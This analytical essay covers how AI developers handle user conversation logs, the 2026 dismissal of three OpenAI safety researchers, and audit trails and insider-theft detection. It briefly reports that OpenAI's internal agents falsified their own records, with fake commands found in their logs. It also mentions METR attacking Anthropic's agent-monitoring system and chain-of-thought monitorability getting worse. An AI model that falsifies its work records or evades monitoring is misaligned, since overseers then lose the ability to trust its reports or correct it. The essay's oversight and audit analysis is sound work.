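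Her order covered a sample of 20 million conversations from tens of billions. OpenAI had to remove identifying details first, and a protective order restricted what the publishers could do with the logs. OpenAI wanted to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations, arguing that more than 99.99% had nothing to do with the case, which would leave fewer than 2,000 that did. But conversations that contain no newspaper text can still matter to OpenAI's defence of fair use, because they show what else people use ChatGPT for. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. He noted that users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily, and held that the court did not have to choose the least intrusive option.

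Even a small error rate in de-identification matters at this scale. If a tenth of the conversations contained identifying details, as in Clio's audit, that would be two million conversations. Software that cleaned 99% of them would still leave identifying details in 20,000.

Character.AI, which runs a service for chatting with AI companions, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 (Futurism, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, 2026). Forty-two attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats (TechSpot, *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*, 2026). In early December the company announced that a buyer had won its platform with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Under the terms it described, user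 data would move to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. If the court approves the sale, what adults confided to an AI companion could pass to a company they did not choose.

Deleting logs early would have protected users better than any promise about who may read them, since nobody can subpoena or buy a conversation that no longer exists. But courts can block deletion, as happened in the New York Times case, where a preservation order overrode deletions that users had asked for.

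### When someone has to read the transcript

Safety researchers object that some dangers appear only in individual conversations. Tamkin and colleagues concede that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. Differential privacy hides such cases, because a result that revealed one unusual conversation would break its privacy guarantee.

Anthropic makes an exception for its own safety work. When it runs Clio to look for abuse, it turns off the minimum group size and the privacy check, and can trace results to individual accounts. Only a small number of authorised staff may see these results. One run exposed a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam, which a person reading transcripts one at a time would probably have missed because no single conversation broke the rules.

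Research on misbehaving models can often be done without user conversations. METR read individual transcripts and found OpenAI's agents falsifying their records, but those transcripts came from the company's internal agents, so user privacy is no reason to withhold them. Faults that appear only with real users are harder to find because they may be very rare. Catching a fault that occurs in one conversation in a million would probably require checking about three million conversations, which would take one person some 25 working years at one a minute. Software therefore has to do the searching whatever the privacy rules are, and people mainly need to read what it flags.

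Since June 2026, Anthropic has applied roughly this rule to business customers who had previously opted out of all data storage. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires most of them to let Anthropic keep their conversations with its most capable models for 30 days, because some attacks show up only across many requests. No employee can read these conversations by default. A few approved reviewers can open one through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag, and every access goes into a log that they cannot alter.

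Many regulated businesses found even this hard to accept, and both companies have since designed systems in which company staff need not read anything. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system that looks for misuse across a customer's conversations and gives OpenAI only the type and severity of a problem. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a version in which customers can store the logs themselves, and the customers' staff review the flags.

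This works well if a thief has stolen an honest customer's password, but badly if the customer is misusing the model, because the reviewer then works for the customer under suspicion. OpenAI could still act on the warning without reading what the customer wrote, but Tamkin and colleagues advise against acting on automated findings without human checks. OpenAI makes one exception for these customers. It retains images that may show child sexual abuse so that a person can review them, because the law requires it to report such material.

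Automated flags also miss things. In one group of conversations that Clio labelled as unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes, Anthropic's classifiers had flagged only 31%. To find out what the classifiers miss, someone has to read conversations they did not flag. The least intrusive way is to ask users for permission and sample conversations from those who agree. People planning an attack are unlikely to agree, so a developer would still need the power to read their conversations without consent. The developer could limit that power to accounts it has a stated reason to suspect, require a second person's approval, and tell the user afterwards unless doing so would help an attacker.

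## The case for letting safety staff share findings under clear rules

A reviewer who finds something alarming in a flagged conversation, or a researcher who finds it in a training log, has to decide whom to tell. Some safety researchers think staff in this position must be able to talk to outside experts as well as their managers, and that unclear rules will frighten many of them into silence. Korbak, Wang and Balesni make this case in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter they wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight groups on 8 October 2026, a week after the company fired them. They argue that safety staff see risks before anyone else and need outside help to work out what to do about them.

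Their main example is monitorability, which is how well someone can tell what a model is doing by reading its chain of thought. They say it is getting worse, and they want companies to agree not to adopt designs that reduce it further. A company that held back alone might fall behind a rival that didn't, so people at different companies have to compare designs. But the design of its next model is one of the things a company most wants to keep secret. Staff can express an opinion without revealing secrets, as 394 OpenAI employees did when they signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition about the pace of AI development, but they can't compare unreleased designs without revealing them.

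Telling a manager may also achieve nothing. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter that 20 Democrats in the US House of Representatives sent to OpenAI on 29 October. According to the letter, two employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. An outside expert could have told the employees whether their worry was reasonable, and perhaps made it harder to dismiss, but could not have made OpenAI slow down.

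If the rules are unclear, cautious employees may keep quiet about things the company would have let them share. Others will copy what their colleagues do and learn only afterwards whether the company allowed it. The three researchers say they were in the second group, and OpenAI says they were not.

### How the dispute unfolded

The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October. *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI's first statement, that the employees had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The statement did not name the employees or anyone they had shared information with. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the three had allegedly given company details to an outside group that tests AI models, including some about how OpenAI's systems are built.

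The Journal identified the three as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They had not commented by 5 October, when Nolan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that the public did not know exactly what they had shared or with whom. It was also unclear whether the information was related to OpenAI's recent security incidents.

The researchers' letter appeared on 8 October. They denied being the source of an article in The Information about a new, less monitorable design, and said the leak had undermined their own work. They did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They had also heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, but said OpenAI had never raised this with them or given them a chance to respond. They asked the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

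OpenAI replied the next day. The News International's *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid ‘suspicious’ exit claims* (2026) quotes the company as saying it found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". OpenAI said that the three had violated clear policies, that it does not fire people for raising concerns, and that it encourages critical debate about safety. It gave no details of the breach. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes its explanation that the work requires "a high degree of trust".

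Later in October, reports emerged that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones. According to Constantin, the company reportedly found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, the researchers were suspected of leaking model designs to an outside expert. The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company.

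These accounts may not concern the same conversations. Korbak says his dismissal was about METR, while the later reports are about someone at Redwood. Redwood had supplied one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, so a conversation with one of its staff could have been part of approved work. It could also have been a private conversation between people in the same field.

Disappearing messages are weak evidence for or against a leak, because many people use them for privacy and someone hiding a leak would use them too. Once the messages are gone, neither OpenAI nor the researchers can use them to prove whether anyone revealed a secret. A written rule could have required staff to discuss unreleased models with outsiders only through channels that keep a record. Turning on disappearing messages for such a conversation would then have broken the rule, whatever the messages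 contained. OpenAI has not said publicly whether it had such a rule.

The House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They set a deadline of 13 November. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups.

### Korbak's contact with METR

*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, Fortune, 2026) reports Korbak's claim that OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," wrote Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact at OpenAI. OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three employees, but did not connect the dismissals with METR or the attack. The reason for Korbak's dismissal is therefore in dispute, and nobody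 has published the messages in question.

Korbak and colleagues write that the investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time". OpenAI says its policies were clear. Both could be true. A ban on sharing confidential information outside approved procedures is clear enough, but a contact could understand it and still not know whether those procedures let him explain why a set of transcripts has a gap.

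The agreement with METR limited what the investigation could cover, but Korbak's account suggests that nobody had written an equally firm list of what OpenAI's own contact could tell the investigators. Suppose METR had asked how the agents' behaviour arose in training, which the agreement excluded, and a contact had answered from memory. He would have helped the investigation and broken its terms. (This example is invented, and nothing public suggests that Korbak did it.)

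Two records would probably have settled most of this dispute: the list of permitted subjects, with every revision dated, and a log of what the contact sent, with a short note after each call. Anyone reviewing his conduct could then compare each message with the rules in force on the day he sent it, so a stricter rule from late August could not count against something he said in July.

### Balesni's edited materials

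Balesni was working with people at other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. He says OpenAI fired him for speaking too much to outside safety organisations. According to the letter, he discussed the work with board members and senior executives, understood that senior people supported it, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He wrote on X that he thought OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. OpenAI denies that safety concerns were the reason, but has not said what, if anything, was wrong with the materials.

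Even on Balesni's account, his permission seems to have rested largely on custom and on what he understood senior people to want. An executive can support a project without approving a particular document, and a manager who knows an employee is talking to outsiders may assume someone else is checking what he sends. If the project then becomes embarrassing or the press reports a leak, both can truthfully say they never approved the disclosure.

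Removing the sensitive details yourself is also hard. Someone can delete every number and name from a document about an unreleased model and still reveal that its reasoning will be harder to read, which may be the secret the company most wanted to keep. The author may not know what a rival has already worked out, or which apparently harmless sentence would tell the rival what it was missing. But a reviewer who removes every hint of the design might leave nothing worth discussing.

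A useful record would contain the original document, the edited version, the list of recipients and the name of the person who approved the edits. If that person had approved the exact version Balesni sent, OpenAI would have had little reason to blame Balesni for its contents. The record would also show whether Balesni had sent something else or added a recipient. OpenAI may hold some of these records but has not published them.

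### Wang and the executive's mailbox

Wang's case has much less to do with sharing. She says the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, the executive had given her access for recruiting, and she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. IT didn't remove it, and she couldn't do so herself. The executive's messages were mixed with her own in her inbox. When she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

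OpenAI has not publicly confirmed or denied this sequence. If it is accurate, the company failed to withdraw an employee's access when she asked, then fired her after she used it by mistake. OpenAI's claim of a breach "beyond what's outlined in the letter" may mean it found more than one accidental click, but the company has not said whether this applies to Wang.

A mailbox permission set to expire automatically, like the AccessManager grants on OpenAI's research supercomputers, would have ended after the recruiting was over, even if IT had lost the request.

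This dispute should also be the easiest of the three to settle. The IT request and her message to the executive would both have dates. A mailbox log, if OpenAI kept one, would show how many of the executive's messages she opened and whether she forwarded any. Opening one message and promptly reporting it would fit her account, but opening dozens over several weeks would be hard to call an accident. An outside reviewer could check all this without reading the emails.

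### Why good intentions are not enough

OpenAI may have had good reasons to act even if all three researchers meant well. It could not take back anything they had shared, and if the details concerned how its systems are built, a few sentences might have done damage. Information can also be stolen from a well-meaning recipient, since a safety researcher's personal phone is probably easier to break into than a developer's servers.

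Even a well-meant disclosure can be unsafe, because warning the world about a design can give a rival the idea. A security team also can't reliably judge people's motives, because a spy would claim to be worried about safety too. Free Press Journal reports that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. That accusation has no known connection to the three researchers, but it helps explain why the company might have had little patience with unexplained private messages.

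Other people rely on the same rules. An executive who gives an assistant access to a mailbox expects the assistant to read only what the job requires. Employees who criticise their company have good reason to want consistent enforcement, since they will be at risk if managers excuse staff they like and fire those they find difficult. Outside evaluators benefit too, because a developer that expects its staff to share secrets informally may be less willing to let evaluators talk to them.

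OpenAI may have details that it hasn't made public. It can hardly publish a secret to show that someone leaked it, and an employer may owe some privacy even to staff it has dismissed. But it could still put the full allegations to the three researchers, or give the evidence to a board committee. The researchers say it did not ask them about the alleged memo. If that's right, the process was unfair on that point even if the decision was correct.

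The public evidence isn't enough to judge whether OpenAI should have fired any of them, or even to be sure that clearer rules would have helped. If the undisclosed breach was a deliberate leak of something obviously secret, the policies were clear enough and the letter's complaint about shifting norms is mostly irrelevant. If the case for firing them rests on METR, edited documents and one email, it depends heavily on rules and records that OpenAI has not shown to anyone outside the company.

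### The dismissals of 2024

OpenAI had an earlier dispute of this kind. In April 2024, The Information reported that the company had fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner worked on a safety team and Izmailov had spent time on one. The firings followed an internal investigation, according to Silicon UK, but it was not clear what either man was accused of leaking.

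Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #8*, relays Aschenbrenner's side. Aschenbrenner wrote a memo about protecting model weights and methods from espionage, and shared it with the board after a major security incident. He says the human resources department officially warned him for sharing it. Before firing him, OpenAI asked him at length about his views on safety and his team's loyalty to the company. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI treated raising concerns as a threat. However, the warning was for sharing the memo with the company's own board, so Aschenbrenner's account of it doesn't settle the separate question of the alleged leak.

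Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, described to Fortune (2024) a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of advanced AI. In June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind signed an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticises them for offering few details. The criticism is partly fair, because readers had little to judge, but it is rather hard on the signatories, who were complaining that they could not give details.

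None of this measures how often fear stops someone from sharing a finding. People who keep quiet leave little evidence, and those who complain publicly may not be typical. A company could learn more by having outsiders survey safety staff anonymously every few months, asking whether they had recently held back from consulting an outside expert and why.

### What a written rule has to settle

Nolan reports that Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research organisation LawAI, said on X that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to private safety groups. Staff who want to consult such groups therefore depend mainly on their employer's rules.

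OpenAI has since written some rules for its pilots with outside assessors. The protocols, published on 16 November, cover discussions with employees, disputes and delays before publication. They should help the next person in Korbak's position. But they apply to embedded assessments, and it is unclear whether Balesni's talks with other companies would count as one.

A broader rule would have to specify who may share what and with whom, who reviews it first, and how soon staff can expect an answer. It would also have to distinguish opinions about safety from descriptions of the company's training methods. The table gives an example.

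| Material | Who may share it | With whom | Review beforehand | Time limit for an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal opinions and published results | Any employee | Anyone | None | None needed |
| A fault in a model, described without the methods behind it | Any safety employee | Named experts who have signed a confidentiality agreement | One trained reviewer from outside the employee's team | Two working days, or four hours during an incident |
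| Records for an agreed investigation | The company's appointed contact or a deputy | The investigators | None for items on a list approved at the start | Four hours for anything not on the list |
| Unpublished designs and training methods | Researchers whom the company authorises by name | Evaluators working on the company's own systems | Two people, one of them from security | Five working days |
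| Weights, passwords and users' conversations | Nobody under this rule | Nobody under this rule | Separate procedures apply | Not applicable |

The list for investigations matters because nobody could review every message during an incident. If a contact answers 30 questions a day and each review takes 10 minutes, the reviewer spends five hours a day on one investigation. Approving kinds of material at the start and reviewing only the exceptions would be far quicker.

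The hardest decisions would fall between the second and fourth rows. For example, "Our next model will be harder to monitor" describes a safety problem and reveals something about the model's design. The rule should include worked examples of such cases, and the company should add to them as reviewers make decisions. Employees could then see how the company had treated a similar request, instead of relying on a colleague's memory of what used to be normal.

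If a reviewer misses the deadline, it would be safer to send the request automatically to someone more senior who does not manage the project, and to record the delay, than to approve or refuse it by default. Default approval could let a secret out without review, and default refusal would let managers block an awkward finding by ignoring the request.

An employee also needs to be able to appeal to someone who did not make the original decision. At OpenAI this could be the Safety and Security Committee, which can already hear Transluce's disputes about access. The employee should be free to tell an outside evaluator that the company refused permission, without revealing the material, much as Apollo Research can disclose the limits on its work.

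Appeals against dismissal matter even more, because the rest of the rule will not reassure staff if breaking it by mistake can end their careers without explanation. A company that suspects a leak can suspend the person's access within minutes, which protects whatever they have not yet shared. Firing them that week adds little protection, so the company could first put the allegations in writing, let the employee answer them, and ask someone outside the management chain to check the evidence.

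## Whether audit trails reveal unauthorised copying by staff

The known cases suggest that audit trails are much more useful for reconstructing a theft than for detecting one. Anyone checking an allegation against an employee would probably start with the audit trail. The arguments for wider access also depend on it, because letting more people read a file is safer if the developer would notice someone taking a copy.

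### What an audit trail records

A useful audit trail entry records who used which file, what they did with it, how much data moved and where it went. For research, it should also record their stated purpose and who approved the access. The table shows an invented day for Dr. Osei, who is looking for the cause of a fault in training run 41.

| Time and person | Action and file | Amount | Destination | Stated purpose | Approval |
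|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13:05, Osei | Read the training log for run 41 | 5 MB | Research server | Explain a jump in the loss | Standing permission for her team |
| 13:40, Osei | Load a checkpoint from run 41 | 2 TB | Research server | Same | Two named colleagues, until Friday |
| 17:50, Osei | Export notes and a chart | 1 MB | Her laptop | Same | Standing permission |
| 23:20, Osei | Export the training logs for runs 1 to 40 | 200 MB | Her laptop | Same | Standing permission |

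The checkpoint is by far the most valuable item here, but its entry is reassuring because two people agreed to the access and the file stayed on the server. The export at 23:20 is more worrying because a rival could learn a good deal from 40 training logs about how the company trains its models. Dr. Osei had permission, though, and may have wanted to compare run 41 with earlier runs on the train the next morning, so somebody would have to ask her why she exported the logs.

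The stated purpose is the easiest field in an audit trail to fake, but it is still useful because a reviewer can compare it with what the person did. Someone who says she is investigating run 41 should mostly be opening files about that run. If she also opened files about 40 other runs, it's reasonable to ask why she needed them.

This trail also ends at the laptop. Unless the company monitors the laptop as well, nobody could tell whether Dr. Osei deleted the files, kept them or gave them to a friend.

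### How a hash chain exposes edits

Someone with enough control over the servers might simply edit the 23:20 entry. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. For each entry, the software uses a hash function, H, to compute a short code from the entry itself and the code before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

Each code therefore depends on every earlier entry. Suppose someone changes "200 MB" to "2 MB" and recomputes the codes. (These codes are invented, and real ones are much longer.)

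| Entry | Original code | Code after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 17:50, export notes and a chart | 7c1a | 7c1a |
| 23:20, export training logs | e904 | 31bd |
| 23:45, log out | 55f2 | a86e |

If the editor had left the old codes in place, anyone recomputing them would have found a mismatch at 23:20. Because the editor recomputed all the later codes, the false log is consistent with itself. Only someone who already holds the original final code, 55f2, can detect the edit, because the log now ends in a86e. That person needs to be outside the editor's control. An outside auditor could make this check without seeing any of the company's files, because the code reveals practically nothing about the entries behind it.

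The auditor also needs new codes often. If the company sends one every hour, an administrator can still rewrite anything from the past hour without contradicting a code the auditor holds.

A hash chain can't show events that the software never recorded, or reveal that someone misused authorised access. It also preserves false entries along with true ones. For example, it would have preserved the fake commands that METR found in the records of OpenAI's agents.

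A developer can test whether an audit trail misses events by having staff make harmless exports at times the logging team doesn't know, then checking that each one was recorded. If 300 randomly chosen test exports were all recorded, the developer can be about 95% confident that the software misses fewer than 1% of exports like them. This estimate doesn't cover kinds of export that nobody thought to test.

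### Why most alerts are false

Nobody can read millions of audit trail entries, so companies use software to flag activity that looks unusual. Harmful copying is presumably rare, which makes it harder to detect.

Suppose a company has 2,000 staff who each work 250 days a year, making 500,000 staff-days, and that harmful copying happens on 10 of them. The software raises an alert on 90% of the harmful days and, by mistake, on 1% of the others.

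- True alerts: 0.90 × 10 = 9
- False alerts: 0.01 × 499,990 ≈ 5,000

Only 9 of about 5,009 alerts are real, or roughly one in 557. The table shows the results for other error rates, assuming each alert takes two hours to check.

| False-alarm rate | Detection rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real | Hours of checking a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 9 | 5,000 | 0.2% | About 10,000 |
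| 0.1% | 90% | 9 | 500 | 1.8% | About 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 90% | 9 | 50 | 15% | About 120 |
| 0.01% | 40% | 4 | 50 | 7% | About 110 |

Checking 5,009 alerts would take five or six people a full year, and an investigator who has dismissed 500 in a row may check the next one less carefully. A false-alarm rate of 0.01% makes the work manageable, but the usual way to reduce false alarms is to make the software less sensitive, which also lowers the detection rate, as in the table's bottom row.

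The percentage of days on which the software noticed copying may understate its chance of catching a thief who copies on several days. If one thief did all the copying, and the software had an independent 40% chance of noticing it each day, the thief would have only a 0.6% chance of going unnoticed for all 10 days. The actual chance is probably higher, because a method that the software misses one day will most likely get past it the next day too.

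Research is also irregular, so unusual activity is a poor sign of harm. Heavy computing use is normal at METR, for instance, which helped to hide the theft of its model credits. Dr. Osei's late export might be both the most unusual and the most useful thing she did all month.

Anthropic planned to plant fake model weights as decoys. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open them, so any alert should rarely be false. But they would catch only people who look for weights. A decoy training log would have to look real, so an honest researcher might well open it.

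Few companies will give researchers real logs that contain known thefts, so it is hard to measure how well detection software works. Researchers often use artificial logs generated by Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Division instead. One version covers 4,000 imaginary employees, of whom five turn malicious. If a program caught four of those five, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to over 99%. The imaginary insiders also behave as their designers expected thieves to. An AI developer would learn more from testing the software on logs of its own researchers' ordinary work, with some staged thefts mixed in.

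### Linwei Ding's theft from Google

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. Prosecutors said he began stealing from the company three years later, while an early-stage Chinese technology company was courting him, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The material described the hardware and software that let Google's data centres train large AI models, and prosecutors said it included chip blueprints. In March 2024, the US Department of Justice announced that a grand jury had indicted him for moving trade secrets from Google's network to a personal account while secretly affiliated with Chinese AI companies.

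Prosecutors alleged that he had uploaded more than 1,200 documents, totalling over 14,000 pages, according to The Wire China, a news magazine. The Australian Computer Society dates the transfers from about May 2022 to April 2023. If the uploads were spread evenly, they would average about five documents per working day, which could easily pass for normal work. At three kilobytes of text per page, the documents would total about 42 megabytes, or more with diagrams, probably too little for a limit on outgoing data to help much.

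In December 2023, two weeks before he quit, Ding downloaded the documents to his own computer. According to the indictment, Google learned within days of his resignation that he had presented himself as the chief executive of a Chinese startup at an investor conference in Beijing. It then searched his network activity history and found the uploads, the earliest of which were about 19 months old.

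So Google had a record of the copying but did not recognise it as theft until outside information gave it a reason to look. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official, told The Wire China that Ding had advertised Google's software in China while looking for investors, and had done so more blatantly than people in similar cases. Google might never have searched its records for a thief who kept quiet.

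The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that a San Francisco jury convicted Ding in January 2026, after an 11-day trial, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the trade-secret counts but threw out the espionage counts, finding too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government. Upload records are good evidence of which files moved and when, but they can't show whom the person hoped to help.

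On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that he must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. He is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

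In the August ruling, Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. If that description is accurate, it is discouraging that the theft went on for about a year at one of the world's best-resourced technology companies. Google may have improved its monitoring since 2023, but a more careful thief would be harder to catch than Ding was.

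### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device hidden in an executive conference room in San Francisco. On 9 October, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who had worked there since July 2025. He has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording private conversations. *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) reports that his trial will begin on 20 January 2027.

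File-access logs would not show what the recording device picked up, whoever planted it, because recording a conversation doesn't involve opening a file. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), meetings in the room often dealt with proprietary research, product plans and unpublished technical progress.

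Other records became useful once staff had found the device. OpenAI concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), the room had no camera at the time, but cameras elsewhere had filmed Alfozan near it about six times that month, although he was not authorised to use the room. The FBI says a camera OpenAI added afterwards filmed him entering the room and checking the hiding place. The complaint also cites enquiries he made through a workplace tool about meeting rooms and calendars.

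Most of this evidence would probably have seemed unremarkable before anyone found the device. Many employees walk past a conference room six times in a month or look up where a meeting is, so an alert for either would have produced many false alarms. The footage from inside the room is more specific, but OpenAI had a reason to install that camera only because someone had found the device.

OpenAI fired Alfozan and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. The strength of that assurance depends on how complete the company's logs are, and it doesn't cover anything people said in person.

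The case for a wider plot has not strengthened since the arrest. Prosecutors told a court in October that Alfozan had been in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, but they have not charged him with espionage. On 24 November Magistrate Judge Alex Tse, who had earlier detained him as a flight risk, agreed to release him on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we’re talking about right now," Tse said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Alfozan will pay half the bond and three long-term friends will guarantee the rest, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). He must wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California.

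Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports that Alfozan's lawyer said in a motion that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors replied that the lawyer was wrong to assume their investigation was over.

Chhabria, also the trial judge in this case, said at a hearing on 17 November that he worried the defence was not getting all the evidence it should. An accused employee may need the audit trail as much as the accuser does. If a complete record of 15 months at the company shows that he opened only files he needed for his job, that would count against a theory that he was also collecting documents. A prosecutor who presents a few suspicious entries should therefore have to hand over the ordinary ones too.

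### Thefts that nobody discovered

Both cases are publicly known because somebody noticed something and prosecutors then brought charges. The public record leaves out thefts that nobody noticed and any that a company dealt with quietly. Ding's case doesn't show that Google catches most thieves within two years, because the public record would look the same whether a hundred others had gone uncaught or none had.

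In principle, a company could estimate how many thefts it has missed by comparing two ways of finding them. Suppose that over several years its log alerts reveal six thefts and tips from colleagues reveal five, with two thefts on both lists. The alerts therefore caught two of the five thefts that colleagues reported. If they caught the same share of all thefts, there were about 15 in total. The two methods together found nine, so the company has probably missed about six.

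This method, which ecologists use to count animals, assumes that the two ways of finding thefts are independent. They may not be, since a careless thief is likely both to trigger an alert and to make colleagues suspicious. The estimate would then be too low. One company is also unlikely to have enough thefts for a reliable estimate.

Staged thefts would work better. A senior manager could authorise a few trusted employees to try to copy harmless marked files, without telling the people who monitor the logs. If those people noticed only three of 20 attempts, the company would have a rough detection rate for thefts of that kind and 17 missed attempts to learn from. METR's attack on Anthropic's system for monitoring AI agents was a similar exercise.

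### What developers should disclose

Outsiders can't judge a company's monitoring without figures like these. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide published in April, propose what developers should tell regulators about the risk from insiders. The disclosures would include:

- who may query, retrain or download the riskiest internal models, and roughly how many people have each kind of access
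- how many people can use versions with weaker safety filters
- how the company monitors access, whether it logs every interaction with the models, and whether software searches those logs for anomalies
- any breaches of security rules, whether or not the person meant harm
- how many people the company flagged as possible risks, as far as employment and privacy law permits

Counting the people with access could be especially useful. If the number who can download a model's weights rose from 50 to 500 in three months, a regulator would know to ask why, even without understanding the company's systems in detail.

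Delaney and colleagues would put all this in a confidential annex, because describing the company's defences could help a malicious insider get around them. That seems right for the details, but it is less convincing for a figure such as the total number of people with access to the weights, which would help the public judge the risk and be of little use to a thief.

The guide also sets a stricter standard for monitoring models than for monitoring people. Where an AI system checks a model's work for sabotage, Delaney and colleagues ask what share of known bad behaviour it catches and how often it raises false alarms. For insiders, they ask only whether the company uses anomaly detection. A company whose software produced nine real alerts among 5,000 false ones could truthfully answer yes. Regulators should ask for both rates here too, preferably measured with staged thefts.

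The guide covers less than its list might suggest, because Delaney and colleagues exclude harm that insiders could do without using their access to internal models. It would not clearly cover the documents Ding took or a conversation in a conference room. A developer could follow the guide closely and still not explain how it logs access to training records or design documents.

### Who should watch the administrators

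The people who run the logging system can usually do more damage than the researchers it monitors, because they may be able to turn it off and they know what it doesn't record.

The most practical answer is probably to divide the work so that administrators of the research systems cannot change the log and administrators of the log cannot open the research files. A separate team would review alerts about both groups. Hiding a theft would then usually take at least two people from different teams, as long as no one holds both sets of passwords.

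Someone also has to receive the latest code from the hash chain. The internal audit team that Gomez and colleagues propose would suit this role because it reports directly to the board. For the same reason, it could handle alerts about executives or the head of security. An embedded evaluator could hold a second copy of the code in case the whole company had a reason to rewrite the log.

Turning off logging should trigger an alert. If each server sends an entry every minute, even when nothing is happening, a separate system can raise the alert after two or three minutes without one. Ordinary crashes will cause some of these gaps, but somebody should still find out who used the server during each gap and what they did.

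These arrangements create a security risk. A log of who opens which file would help an attacker choose which files to steal and whose account to target, so the reviewers should see only the parts they need. Their own searches should go into a log they can't edit.

### What monitoring costs staff

In the illustration above, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce 2.5 false alerts a year for every employee. At 0.01%, about one employee in 40 would face one a year. Most of these alerts might lead only to a short, polite question. But some people would trigger far more alerts than others, such as those who work at night, visit family abroad or, like many safety researchers, need files from many teams. If managers hear about the questions, employees may start avoiding the kind of work that triggers them.

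An audit trail can also show who has been reading about a safety incident, so a manager could use it to guess which employee had complained to the board. After the dispute over OpenAI's dismissed researchers, whose personal phones the company reportedly checked, some staff may expect any new monitoring to be misused. Monitoring work files is easier to justify than searching a personal phone because the company owns the files and can explain the rules in advance. Those rules could limit use of the log to security investigations and require two people to approve any search for a named employee. The company could also tell employees about such a search once the investigation ends.

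Monitoring can protect staff as well. A complete mailbox log, for example, might support Jasmine Wang's account of the email she opened.

The company also has to decide how long to keep the records. Deleting them early protects employees' privacy but can erase evidence of copying. When Google searched Ding's history at the end of 2023, his last transfers were about eight months old. If Google had deleted such records after six months, it would have found none of his transfers, and if it had deleted them after a year, it would have found only those from 2023. A reasonable compromise would be to keep a brief record of each export for several years, since these entries reveal little about a person's daily life, and to delete more intrusive records, such as searches and messages, within weeks unless they are needed for an investigation.

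## Whether AI agents need the same limits as staff

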